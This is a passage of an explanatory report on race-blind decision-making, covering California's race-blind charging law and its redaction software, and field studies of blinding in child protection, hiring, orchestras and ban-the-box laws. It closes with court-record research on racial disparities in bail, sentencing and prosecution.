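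Walia and colleagues tried to measure how much a reader could infer about an arrestee's race from a report. They used 1,445 reports, each involving one arrestee whose race the police had recorded. A language model rated each kind of signal in a narrative from 0 to 100 for how strongly it suggested that the arrestee was not white. The researchers then built statistical models that predicted race from these ratings, leaving out different signals each time.

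They scored each model with the AUC, the ranking measure used to validate risk tools. Here the AUC is the chance that, given one non-white and one white arrestee from the same county, the model rates the non-white arrestee as more likely to be non-white.

| Information in the model | AUC within a county | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the narrative | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What the state's rule leaves | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
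| What bc2 leaves | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Basic facts, such as the alleged crime | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

In 100 such pairs, the model would rank about 82 correctly from the original narratives, 70 under the state's rule, 63 after bc2 and 53 from the basic facts alone. The researchers treat the basic facts as the floor because prosecutors have to know them. The AUC under the state's rule is 0.173 above that floor, and bc2's extra redactions reduce this gap by 0.075, or 43%. Walia and colleagues therefore recommend that California add location and more physical features to its list. The ranges for the state's rule and bc2 overlap slightly, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

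These figures describe perfect redaction, because the researchers deleted the ratings for each signal instead of testing the text that bc2 produced. Language models may also be better or worse than an experienced prosecutor at guessing race. In a few of the 2021 pilot's tests, one of the researchers read pairs of redacted reports, only one of which involved a Black suspect, and correctly picked that report 70% of the time. A statistical model given only the alleged crimes would have been right 63% of the time.

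Some files can also still reveal race even when the average does not show it. In 532 of the original narratives, the model predicted with more than 90% confidence whether the arrestee was white. After bc2 redacted the narratives, the model still did so in 172 of them. This is partly because the reports came from all over the country, and whether an arrest took place in Idaho or Mississippi is a strong clue to race. That clue would not help a prosecutor distinguish between suspects in her own county.

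### Counties' compliance and costs

When Walia and colleagues asked all 58 counties in early 2025 how they were complying, 29 said they used bc2 and 17 used other systems. Five said they were not complying, including San Francisco, where the first pilot had taken place. The other seven did not answer. San Francisco's district attorney wanted about $1.4 million a year for software, six paralegals and another attorney, according to GovTech's *Shifting to 'Race-Blind' Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys' Technology*. The law has no penalty for noncompliance.

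The offices that supplied figures on bc2 completed 119,030 blind reviews in 2025, nearly half of them in Los Angeles. They had referred 164,058 cases, so more than a quarter never had a successful blind review. Los Angeles completed 63% of its reviews, and the other offices completed 85%. Outside Los Angeles, prosecutors most often said they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, giving this reason in almost 3,700 cases. Even good software may not prevent this, because a prosecutor can learn about a case from a detective's phone call.

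Race-blind charging can be expensive even when the software is free. Santa Clara County uses bc2, a free program, but estimated its labour and vendor costs at $2.0 million for the financial year to June 2025 and $4.3 million for the next, according to the Commission on State Mandates. The county had to connect the program to its case-management system, train staff and move police departments from paper to electronic files. Sutter County, which is much smaller and pays a private vendor, estimated its costs at about $39,000 and then $21,000. The city of Sacramento redacts by hand, and its two charging attorneys together spend about 20 extra hours a week on the process.

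Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Poggio reports that prosecutors who use bc2 say a blind review adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case, though this is anecdotal. In the *Letter from District Attorneys Across California in Support of Test Claim 24-TC-07* (2025), 45 district attorneys point out that a suspect in custody must appear in court within two court days. Police reports sometimes arrive only hours before the deadline, and the office then has to redact the report and review it twice.

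In August 2026 the Commission voted 6–0 that the state must reimburse counties and cities for costs since July 2023. The three local governments that brought the claim estimated the statewide cost at $50 million. The ruling covers setting up the process, redacting the narrative, the first review and the required records. It does not cover the second review, which prosecutors already had to do, or blind reviews of crimes that the law lets offices exclude. The Commission will consider training and computer upgrades separately. The state does not require offices to redact addresses by hand, so an office that does would presumably pay for it itself. The ruling therefore gives offices little financial reason to remove the signals that Walia and colleagues found most useful to hide.

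### What a blinded prosecutor may assume

Some critics object to the law's aim. Public defenders told Poggio that police bias shapes cases long before prosecutors see them. Tambornino's *Justice without Sight?* repeats Shaffer's concern that blinding could stop some prosecutors from offsetting that bias.

Walia and colleagues raise a different worry, that a prosecutor who cannot see a suspect's race may assume one. If most arrestees in her county are Black, she may assume that every suspect is Black. She would then give every suspect the harsher treatment she gives Black suspects.

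Suppose that 80 of every 100 suspects in a county are Black, and that a prosecutor who knows race charges 60% of Black suspects and 50% of white suspects with similar files. She charges 48 Black and 10 white suspects, for a total of 58. If she can't see race and assumes that everyone is Black, she charges 60% of both groups, for a total of 60. This closes the racial gap only by raising the number of white suspects charged from 10 to 12. If she instead treats each suspect as an average of the two groups, she charges 58% of both, and the total stays at 58. The gap disappears in both cases, so researchers also need to measure whether blinding raises the overall charging rate.

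The evidence on how hiding race changes decisions is weak. Prosecutors in the San Francisco pilot made harsher decisions when they saw the redacted report than when they saw the full file, but the full file also added evidence, so race may not explain the difference. In two experiments by Mallari and colleagues, hiding race made online workers predict reoffending more often in one and less often in the other.

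### The randomised trial

Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023), in *Blind Justice*, registered a trial that could answer the question. The plan, as updated in December 2024, was to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to ordinary charging or the two-stage procedure. Four sites would split their cases evenly, while the fifth and largest, with 24,700 cases, would assign only a tenth to ordinary charging. In total, 34,380 cases would have a blind review and 14,620 would go through ordinary charging.

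The main outcome is whether the procedure narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. The researchers also planned to measure whether it changes charging rates overall, partly because they feared prosecutors might lose empathy for people whose names and neighbourhoods are hidden. A third measure is the extra time a blind review takes.

Even this many cases may be too few to detect a change in the racial gap. The researchers assumed that prosecutors had been charging Black and Hispanic arrestees 2.75 percentage points more often than white arrestees, and that the procedure would remove 90% of that gap. In their simulations, the trial then had an 81% chance of detecting the change, but the chance would be roughly one in three if the procedure removed only half of the gap. A smaller effect is quite possible, because some of the gap may come from differences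 between the cases, which blinding would not remove. The trial is better able to detect a general change in severity, with an 80% chance of finding a rise or fall of 2.25 points in the overall charging rate. The researchers expected to improve these chances by adjusting for facts about each case.

Every prosecutor in the trial learns the suspect's race before making the final decision. The trial therefore tests whether recording a race-blind first decision, and having to explain any change to it, affects the final one. A prosecutor who wants to avoid writing explanations might keep the blind decision even when the full file gives her a good reason to change it. The researchers randomised cases rather than prosecutors, so the same prosecutor may handle cases with and without blind review. If blind reviews make her more careful about race in her other cases too, the trial will understate their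 benefit.

The offices that take part may also be unusual. The researchers planned to work with offices in Missouri, Washington and California, according to *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview published by Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders. Chohlas-Wood says there that prosecutors are often wary of research on their own decisions. Those who volunteer may have less bias to remove than those who refuse. In California, the law requires a blind review for the cases it covers, which makes it hard to form a comparison group without one.

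Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently finished, but the researchers do not appear to have published any results. Chohlas-Wood told Poggio in 2025 that he would be content to find no effect, and told Arnold Ventures that his nightmare was a well-meant policy that made things worse. The San Francisco pilot, with 416 blind reviews, is still the main published comparison of blind and ordinary charging.

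## Field studies of blinding in child protection and hiring

Child-protection agencies and employers tried blinding well before California's prosecutors did, and researchers have published results from both fields. In child protection, the usual method is a blind removal meeting, in which a committee that does not know the family's race or neighbourhood considers whether to take a child into care.

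### Blind removals in Nassau County

Nassau County, New York, introduced blind removal meetings around 2011, when Black children there were far more likely than white children to enter foster care. Caseworkers already had to present each case to a committee of supervisors, managers and a lawyer before removing a child. Under the new procedure, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *The power of wishful thinking*, they leave out names, race, ethnicity, addresses and other details, such as receipt of benefits, that the county considers irrelevant to safety. The caseworker has visited the home, knows these details and chooses which facts the committee hears, so her bias can still shape the decision.

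The method spread largely because of a TED talk by Jessica Pryce, a researcher at Florida State University who had studied the county. She said that Black children made up 57% of those entering foster care in 2011 and 21% five years later. More than a million people watched the talk, and in October 2020 New York State required all its counties to adopt blind removals.

State data do not support the 21% figure. The blog Child Welfare Monitor obtained yearly data from the state, and California Health Report's *Color Blind Ambition* (2021) published another set.

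| Black share of children removed, Nassau County | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child Welfare Monitor | 45% | 57% | 46% | 57% | 37% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| California Health Report | – | 54% | – | 62% | 36% | – | 53% | 42% |

The share fell sharply between 2010 and 2016, but 2010 was an unusually high year and 2016 an unusually low one. By the blog's figures, the share was higher in 2020 than in 2009, before the programme began. The two sets of figures differ by up to 8 percentage points for the same year. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told California Health Report that the county had counted multiracial children in some years and not in others. Pryce replied that she had relied on the county's own data.

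Black children's share of removals also varies because the numbers are small. The county removed 429 children in 2009 and only 91 in 2020, and with 91 children, chance alone could easily move the share 10 points in either direction. The share also doesn't show the biggest change, which is that removals fell sharply for all children. By the blog's figures, the county removed about 194 Black children in 2009 and 45 in 2020, a fall of 77%, while removals of other children fell by 80%. Blinding is unlikely to be the main cause, because a fall that large would have required the county to change much more than its meetings.

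### Kent County and its neighbours

Kent County, Michigan, started blind removals in August 2019. In the following year it removed 78 Black children, down from 110 the year before. But total removals fell by about half, partly during the pandemic, and the share of children of colour in foster care rose slightly.

*The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) is the first quantitative study of the method. It compares the change in Kent County with the change over the same period in four other large Michigan counties that had not adopted the method. This design removes the effect of statewide changes, provided Kent would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other counties. The comparison ends in March 2020 to keep the pandemic from distorting it.

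They found no evidence that blinding narrowed the racial gap in removals, which was already small. The median time from the start of an investigation to a removal rose from about 14 days to about 27 in Kent County, but by only about 3 days elsewhere. The committee considers children whom an investigator already believes to be in imminent danger, so the delay may leave some of them at risk for longer. It may also give staff time to find a relative who can take the child.

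The study could have missed a moderate effect. At the previous year's rate, Kent would have removed about 64 Black children in the seven months after the change, and chance could move that number by about 16 either way. The study's explanation of why blinding could change so little is stronger. Most of the racial difference in foster care came from the decision to investigate, and Michigan investigated Black children about twice as often as white ones.

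Suppose investigators look into the homes of 800 out of 10,000 Black children and 400 out of 10,000 white children, then remove 3.4% of the Black children they investigate (27) and 3.2% of the white children (13). If a blind committee removed 3.3% of the investigated children in each group, it would remove 26 Black children and 13 white children, so eliminating the gap in removal rates would change the outcome for one child.

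### The Los Angeles pilot

Los Angeles County ran a pilot in two offices from August 2022 to August 2023. A panel heard each case in the West Los Angeles office, while a single administrator with no role in the investigation heard each case in Compton-Carson. Planners expected each case to take an hour and a half to prepare and up to 45 minutes to present, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services' *Updated Response to the July 13, 2021 Board Motion* (2021). Staff skipped the procedure if a child was in immediate danger or if they needed photographs to document an injury, since a photograph would show the child's skin.

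In *Beyond Blind Removal*, Howard, Franke and colleagues (2024) evaluated the pilot for the University of California, Los Angeles. They found that both offices removed fewer children over the five years they examined, but Black children remained overrepresented. They also report that the process made staff more aware of how race affects their decisions.

The pilot can't show whether blinding changed who went into care. *Flying blind* (Cohen, 2024) points out that the evaluators had no comparison office and that West Los Angeles sent only 21 of 46 eligible children to the panel. The panel agreed with the caseworker about 19 of them, and the other two children's situations had apparently improved in the meantime. About a third of the children removed by that office are Black, so the panel may have considered only about seven Black children. The evaluators did not report how often the Compton-Carson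 administrator disagreed.

The county was also running programmes that took the opposite approach. One asked staff to pay special attention to every case involving a Black child and to consider the family's culture. Cohen notes that in Compton-Carson, the blind review kept Black families from a discussion with community members that usually took place before a removal, because that meeting depended on knowing their race. Many staff saw the two approaches as contradictory. Pryce disagrees. *The Case for Race-Blind Foster Care Removal Decisions* argues that blind removals are meant to ensure that an agency has clear evidence of danger before it separates a family, and that they do not assume race is unimportant.

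Hiding race can also conflict with other duties. In September 2022 California's governor vetoed a bill to fund pilots in up to five more counties, citing cost and possible effects on compliance with the Indian Child Welfare Act. That law sets special rules for cases involving Native American children, so an agency must know which children are Native American to follow it.

### Unequal treatment at each stage

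Jason Baron and Joseph Ryan, two of the three researchers who studied Kent County, also worked on a study that appears to contradict their findings there. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 200,000 reports of suspected abuse or neglect in Michigan between 2008 and 2019. A report about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care than a report about a white child who faced the same risk at home.

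Michigan handles a child protection report in two stages. A screener answers the call, which typically lasts about 15 minutes, and decides whether the state should investigate. An investigator then visits the family and decides whether to seek the child's removal. Screeners referred calls about Black children for investigation 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children at equal risk. Investigators placed Black children in care 1.7 percentage points more often, on a base of about 3.4%. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the gap in placements and investigators for the rest.

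The researchers measured risk by whether the state investigated the family again within six months. They could not observe this for children in care, just as courts cannot observe what detained defendants would have done. But some investigators leave nearly all the children they see at home. Because Michigan assigns calls and cases to staff almost at random, those children's later records show roughly how many Black and white children in the whole population are at risk.

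Baron, Goldstein and Ryan compared all the Black and white children whom the state investigated, while Baron, Doyle and colleagues compared Black and white children with the same future risk. The following invented example shows how both results can be true.

| 1,000 investigated children of each race | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| At risk if left at home | 250, of whom 10 removed (4%) | 100, of whom 8 removed (8%) |
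| Not at risk | 750, of whom 15 removed (2%) | 900, of whom 18 removed (2%) |
| All | 25 removed (2.5%) | 26 removed (2.6%) |

The overall rates are almost identical, but a Black child at risk is twice as likely to go into care as a white child at risk. This could happen if neighbours or teachers report Black families on weaker grounds, so that fewer of the investigated Black children are in danger. The studies also describe gaps differently. Baron, Doyle and colleagues found a gap of about 1 percentage point, nearly a third of the usual removal rate, when they compared investigated children without allowing for future risk.

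The researchers found the gap almost entirely among children at risk, as in the example. In this group, 8% of calls about Black children and 4% of calls about white children led to foster care. They suggest that investigators may leave too many white children in dangerous homes. Investigators were less likely to remove children of their own race, and most investigators in Michigan are white. Earlier research in the state had found that at-risk children of both races did better in foster care. By a rough calculation, reducing Black children's removal rate to the white rate would widen the racial gap in adult criminal convictions by 10%.

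That interpretation depends on the measure of risk. A second investigation happens only if someone reports the family again, and if people report Black families more readily, some of the Black children counted as at risk were safe. The researchers tried many other measures and got similar results, but most records of abuse depend on somebody noticing and reporting it. Cohen argues instead that the higher numbers of Black children in care reflect greater need. She cites research which found that, in the years before the pandemic, agencies across the country were less likely to remove a reported Black child than a reported white one.

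If Baron, Doyle and colleagues are right, a blind committee meets too late to correct most of the problem. Suppose investigators seek to remove a Black child when the danger is at least 60 on a scale of 100, and a white child when it is at least 80. A blind committee that approves removals at 70 or above will reject the removal of Black children between 60 and 70. It will never hear about the white children between 70 and 80, because no investigator asked to remove them. The committee can therefore correct harshness towards Black families, but not leniency towards white ones or disparities that arise in screening.

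### Anonymous CVs

Employers can blind the first stage of hiring because recruiters read CVs before they meet applicants. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, tested anonymous CVs with the French public employment service. Hiring firms chose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned those that did to receive either anonymous CVs or CVs with names. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

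One of the researchers' two explanations is that the firms chose to take part, so they may already have favoured minority candidates. Suppose that 60 of every 100 firms volunteer, and that their interview rate is 2 percentage points higher for minority candidates than for similar majority candidates. At the other 40 firms, it is 5 points lower. If anonymous CVs removed these gaps, minority candidates would lose 2 points relative to majority candidates in the trial. If every firm had to use anonymous CVs, minority candidates would gain 0.8 points on average, because the gains at the 40 firms would outweigh the losses at the 60.

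The other explanation is that a name can change how a recruiter reads the rest of a CV. A recruiter might take two points off a majority candidate's score for a year out of work, but only one point off a minority candidate's, because she knows discrimination makes it harder for them to find work. If the names were hidden, she would take two points off both. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar argument for showing race to an admissions algorithm.

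In a Swedish trial, by contrast, anonymous applications helped both women and immigrants from non-Western countries reach an interview, according to Kim, Kim and Sung (2025) in *Pre-Analysis Plan for "The Effects and Dynamics of Blind Hiring"*. Women also received more job offers, but the immigrants' advantage faded at the interview, where employers could see them. Blinding one stage can therefore move discrimination to the next, as it might in California if prosecutors chose harsher charges for Black suspects after the blind review.

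In 2017 economists in the Australian government published a large randomised trial in which public servants tended to favour women and minority candidates when they could identify them. Hiding names therefore reduced those candidates' chances. Reason's *Junk science* uses this trial to dispute the most famous study of blinding, which was of orchestras.

### Auditions behind a screen

From the 1970s, many American orchestras put a screen between the musicians and the jury at auditions. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records and concluded that the screen made women more likely to advance and to be hired. They compared the same musician's results with and without a screen, because women's overall success rates could mislead. Suppose that ten experienced women enter an audition without a screen and three advance. An audition with a screen attracts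 the same ten and another 20 with less experience, and four of the experienced women and two of the others advance. The success rate for the experienced women has risen from 30% to 40%, but the rate for all women has fallen from 30% to 20%.

Comparing only musicians who appeared in both kinds of audition solves this problem but leaves few cases. Goldin and Rouse say in their abstract that some estimates have large standard errors and that one persistent effect goes the other way. That effect came from the semi-final round, where the screen seemed to hurt women. Journalists and other researchers nonetheless repeated the paper's figure that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing by 50%.

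Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, wrote in 2019 that he could not work out where the 50% came from and that such imprecise estimates did not deserve so much attention. Goldin replied that it came from cases where the same people had auditioned both blind and non-blind, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, Pallesen examined the hiring figures. Women were about 5 percentage points more likely than men to be hired in a completely blind audition. Over all rounds the difference was about 1 point, and neither difference was statistically significant.

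The criticism is fair, but the orchestra study doesn't show that the screen had no effect either. Juries may well have discriminated against women, but the data are too thin to measure how much the screen helped. Advocates of blind removals often use orchestras as their model, but the study is weak support for blinding in child protection.

### Laws that hide criminal records

More than a hundred American cities, counties and states have "ban the box" laws, which stop some employers from asking about criminal records on an application form, though they can usually ask later. These laws do the reverse of blinding employers to race, since they hide the record while employers can still guess an applicant's race from a name. Supporters hoped the laws would particularly help Black men, who are more likely to have records.

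An employer who wants to avoid people with criminal records may use race as a proxy, a form of statistical discrimination. Suppose that 30 of 100 Black applicants and 10 of 100 white applicants have a record. If the application form has a box asking about records, an employer who rejects everyone with a record calls back 70 Black and 90 white applicants. If the form has no box and he rejects any group in which he expects more than 25% to have a record, he calls back all 100 white applicants and no Black ones. The 70 Black applicants without a record lose their callbacks because they can no longer show that they don't have one. If the form also hid names, so that he could not tell the groups apart, he would expect 20% of all applicants to have a record and would call back everyone.

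In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2016) sent fictitious job applications to employers before and after New Jersey and New York City barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They sent about 15,000, according to CJCJ's *Ban the Box*, and randomly varied the applicants' race and criminal record. Among employers that removed the question, white applicants received about 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and over 40% more afterwards. Because the applications were otherwise alike, this is strong evidence that employers relied more on race when they couldn't see criminal records.

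In a nationwide study, Doleac and Hansen found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 5.1%, according to EconoFact, a site on which economists summarise research. Employment rose among older Black men with little education and among highly educated Black women, Kreuze reports for PBS. That pattern fits the theory, since employers would assume that people in these groups are less likely to have a recent conviction. EconoFact describes similar findings for other kinds of information. When states stopped employers from checking credit histories, Black job-seekers became 7% to 16% less likely to find work. When states allowed drug tests, employment among low-skilled Black men rose by 7% to 30%.

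Later work casts doubt on the national result. Burton and Wasser, in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded some of the laws. After the corrections, one national survey still showed about the same fall in employment, but a second no longer showed any effect, and the two results differ by more than chance would explain. Other researchers have found that Black men gained from the laws and Black women lost, as employers began to ask for more education and experience in place of a clean record.

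This dispute does not undermine Agan and Starr's experiment, which measured callbacks from particular employers. Applicants who get fewer callbacks from one set of firms may find work at others, so a wider gap in callbacks need not reduce total employment. But the dispute does mean that nobody has a reliable estimate of how many jobs the laws eliminated or created.

Liu (2024) argues that restricting information can draw employers' attention to it, and that some may look for it because they know it is missing. She examined this in two studies with over 600 participants. Employers who know an applicant's name may be able to find the information online.

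### Which kinds of bias blinding removes

In the French and Australian trials, blinding hurt the candidates it was meant to help because the people deciding had been favouring them. An organisation may have some decision makers who favour these candidates and others who are biased against them. If one recruiter marks minority candidates down by a point and another marks them up by a point, the average gap is zero and anonymous CVs will not change it. They will still change individual candidates' results, which will no longer depend on which recruiter reads the file.

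The effect of blinding depends on the reason for a bias as well as its direction. Hiding a candidate's group makes recruiters' choices less accurate if their beliefs about the group are correct, but can improve those choices if they dislike the group or are wrong about it. Uchida (2025) separated these possibilities in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal*, using submissions to an international neuroscience conference. She assigned 245 reviewers so that each of 657 papers had two who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Five years later she checked how often other researchers had cited each paper and whether a journal had published it.

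Reviewers who saw names scored students' papers lower than senior researchers' papers. Hiding names cut that gap by more than 60% and would have nearly eliminated the 12% gap in acceptances. It also cut the gap between authors from the top 20 institutions and everyone else by about 30%. Blind reviewers and reviewers who saw names preferred papers of about the same quality, and Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations.

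In a second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how each paper would turn out. Part of the students' disadvantage came from reviewers' mistaken beliefs about the quality of their papers, but more came from beliefs about other things, especially how good a talk the author would give. Neither set of beliefs explained the preference for top institutions, so some reviewers may have favoured prestige. Blinding worked here because reviewers could learn little about the papers from the names that they couldn't learn from the text. At a bail hearing, however, the defendant's sex does add information about risk that the record lacks.

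Student status and institutional rank are not protected attributes. Uchida found no significant effect of blinding on the gender gap, but the estimates were too noisy to be conclusive. Kim and colleagues plan a more direct test in hiring. They will ask at least 100 human-resources staff and at least 100 software engineers at American technology firms to rate real students' CVs, either with no name or with an invented name that suggests a race and gender. The students have also taken a coding test, so the researchers can check whether the ratings match ability. They published the plan in October 2025, and no results have appeared yet.

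An employer or agency could adapt Uchida's design to find out which groups its own staff favour before hiding information from all of them. It would show each application to some reviewers with the name and to others without it, then compare the scores by applicant group. Someone outside the panel would need to record each applicant's race and sex. A small organisation would need years of applications to detect a modest gap.

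## Court records: how prosecutors and judges respond to race and to risk scores

Few courts have tried hiding defendants' race, but nearly all keep records, which cover far more decisions than any blinding experiment. Between November 2008 and November 2013, judges in New York City released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants before trial. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates how much of this 7.2-point gap came from treating white and Black defendants of equal risk differently.

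### Why a raw gap does not show bias

Suppose a judge releases 90% of the defendants who would stay out of trouble and 50% of those who would miss court or commit a crime, whatever their race. If 30% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants are in the second group, she releases 78% of white defendants and 74% of Black ones. The 4-point gap appears even though she treats people of equal risk equally. Economists call this omitted variable bias, because the comparison leaves out each defendant's risk.

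Researchers often try to solve this problem by comparing defendants with the same charge and criminal record, but that can hide discrimination. Suppose another judge detains everyone with an old drug conviction, even though these convictions do not predict trouble. If police searches have left 20% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants with such a conviction, she will detain Black defendants twice as often without good reason. But a comparison of people with the same record will show no racial gap. Arnold and colleagues call this included variable bias. In New York, the gap was 6.8 points after they adjusted for the courtroom and the time of the hearing, and 5.2 after they also adjusted for the charge and record, but neither figure compares people of equal risk.

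Many courts assign cases to judges in a way that helps with this problem. In New York City, judges rotate through day and night shifts and defendants have their hearings shortly after arrest, so which judge a defendant gets depends mostly on when and where the police made the arrest. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment. Judges who work in the same courtroom at similar times see much the same mix of defendants, so differences in their decisions are probably due to the judges.

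### Judges in Cook County

*Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2012) uses the random assignment of cases to judges to study sentencing in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. It covers 34,227 felony cases that began between 1995 and 2001 and were handled by 70 judges. One of the researchers spent several days at the courthouse, where clerks typed each case number into a computer that picked a judge at random.

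The judges incarcerated 51% of Black defendants and 38% of white ones. That gap could reflect differences between the cases. But if race influenced no judge, every judge should have had the same gap, apart from chance.

To estimate how much variation chance could produce, the researchers created 1,000 artificial versions of the data. In each version, they replaced every case's outcome with that of a randomly chosen case from the same month with a defendant of the same race. The racial gap in incarceration rates varied more among the real judges than in the artificial data. It was 18 percentage points larger for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. The true difference is probably smaller, because the average judge had only about 68 white defendants, and chance could easily move the incarceration rate for so few people by 6 points. The racial gap in sentence length was 10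 months larger for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th, but chance could explain that difference.

A judge's age, sex and previous career did not predict the size of the gap. There was somewhat stronger evidence that Black judges had smaller gaps, and judges who were harsher overall had larger ones.

This method detects differences between judges, so it can miss a bias they all share. If every judge added 10 percentage points to a Black defendant's chance of prison, all 70 would have the same gap and the test would not detect the bias. When judges do differ, the test can't show which of them are unfair, or whether some favour Black defendants while others favour white ones. Judges may also differ in how severely they treat drug crimes, which would affect the racial gap if more Black defendants faced drug charges. Abrams and colleagues found signs of this, but the racial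 gap also varied between judges in non-drug cases.

### Bail in New York City

Arnold and colleagues studied the average size of the disparity and how it varied, using 595,186 cases and 268 judges. They defined the disparity as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, and counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

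Nobody knows what each detained defendant would have done if released, but judges who release almost everyone provide useful evidence, as the most lenient investigators did in the Michigan child-protection study. The share of released defendants who commit misconduct tends to rise as judges release more people, so the researchers extended this trend to a judge who releases everyone. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if all were released.

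The table applies those two estimates to the city's raw figures.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, of every 100 defendants | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Released and then committed misconduct | 20.4 | 23.1 |
| Would commit misconduct if everyone were free | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Release rate among those who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would | 59% | 53% |

Of every 100 white defendants, 65.4 would not commit misconduct, and judges released 56.3 of them, or 86%. Of every 100 Black defendants, 56.4 would not commit misconduct, and judges released 46.4 of them, or 82%. Black defendants were less likely to be released than white defendants who would have behaved the same way, whether well or badly. The average difference in the table is nearly 5 points.

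The researchers' own calculation, which adjusts for courtroom and time, gives 4.2 points. That is 62% of the 6.8-point gap, and the rest reflects differences in risk. The 4.2-point figure is their most cautious estimate, and two other ways of extending the trend give 5.4 points. They estimate that 87% of the judges treated Black defendants less favourably than white defendants of equal risk. To close the gap, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

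The result depends on extending the trend correctly, but for the disparity to disappear, 51.6% of Black defendants would have to commit misconduct if released, 17 points more than the estimate for white defendants. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people, the estimate of Black defendants' misconduct is too high and the true disparity is larger than 4.2 points. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police. In their most flexible checks, the estimates were similar but too imprecise to rule out a disparity of zero.

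A disparity of this kind doesn't show that judges reacted to race itself. A judge who never learned defendants' races would also produce one by giving too much weight to arrests in heavily policed districts. When the researchers adjusted for charges and criminal records, the New York disparity fell only from 4.2 points to 3.5, so most of it did not come from the facts in their data. It may have come from other things the judges saw or heard.

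In a more detailed model of the judges' decisions, an estimated 65% of the white defendants whom judges narrowly decided to release would commit misconduct, compared with 58% of the Black defendants. Judges therefore took a greater risk on white defendants, but the model cannot distinguish whether they favoured them or misjudged the risk.

It also suggests statistical discrimination, because judges seem to have taken Black defendants' higher average risk into account. Judges also seem to have had less reliable information about individual Black defendants. This helped those defendants, because a judge who can't tell who is dangerous relies more on the group's average, and the average risk was low enough for release.

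Each judge's disparity was fairly stable over time, so a court could use past records to identify the judges with the largest disparities. Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas that set release rates by race. Quotas for every judge nearly eliminated the overall disparity, and quotas for only the 20% of judges with the largest disparities reduced it by 36%. Arnold and colleagues did not consider whether such quotas would be lawful. Telling judges about their disparities may not be enough, since it did not narrow the gap in Dobbie's later experiment.

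### Prosecutors who discount Black defendants' records

New York judges treated Black defendants less favourably than white defendants of equal risk. Shaffer studied 336,000 felony cases that 1,602 North Carolina prosecutors handled from 2010 to 2019, and found that Black defendants received milder treatment than white defendants with similar files.

She gives the example of two men arrested in Alamance County in July 2017 for separate break-ins. Each had one earlier conviction for breaking and entering and two for possessing cocaine, and each faced eight to ten months in prison. The Black man received six months of probation after the prosecutor reduced his charge to a misdemeanour. The white man's charge remained a felony, and he received eight months in prison.

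Black and white defendants who had no felony record and were arrested for similar offences were about equally likely to go to prison. Each additional low-level felony conviction raised the chance of prison by 7.2 percentage points for Black defendants and 9.0 points for white defendants. Among the quarter of defendants with the longest records, who averaged four earlier felonies, white defendants were 10 points more likely to go to prison than similar Black defendants.

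Between 2005 and 2009, Black and white defendants with similar records went to prison at almost identical rates. At the start of the 2010s, white defendants with felony records were 7% more likely to go to prison than similar Black defendants, and by the end of the decade they were 21% more likely. The gap grew because of the weight given to earlier convictions for possessing drugs or weapons. Those cases usually begin when an officer decides to stop someone, while theft and violence cases more often begin with a report from a victim or witness. Shaffer suggests that people in the courts had come to doubt the fairness of the police.

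To test that explanation, she and two colleagues surveyed 203 North Carolina prosecutors in 2020. They asked the prosecutors to rate, from 0 to 100, two explanations for why Black defendants were more likely to go to prison. One was that Black defendants had committed more serious crimes, and the other was that people saw the same conduct as more serious when a Black person was responsible. Shaffer then linked the answers to 66,603 of the prosecutors' past cases.

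Prosecutors who blamed conduct more than bias sent similar Black and white defendants to prison at the same rate. The whole racial gap in prison rates came from prosecutors who blamed bias at least as much as conduct. The pattern also held among prosecutors in the same crime unit of the same office, where cases are assigned almost at random, so different caseloads are unlikely to explain it. Conservative and liberal prosecutors with the same beliefs about bias showed similar patterns.

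Most of the prosecutors answered after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when some may have wanted to seem concerned about racism. This can't have changed the outcomes of cases they had already closed, but those cases might have changed their beliefs. A prosecutor who had often seen weak evidence against Black defendants might have become more lenient and more convinced that the system was biased.

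Prosecutors don't decide prison sentences alone. Defence lawyers and judges may push harder for leniency towards Black defendants with long records, and prosecutors who believe that bias exists may agree more readily. Shaffer also notes that some prosecutors may know which officers make doubtful arrests. If they are acting on that knowledge, hiding the defendant's race would not stop them.

### How blinding can pass earlier bias on

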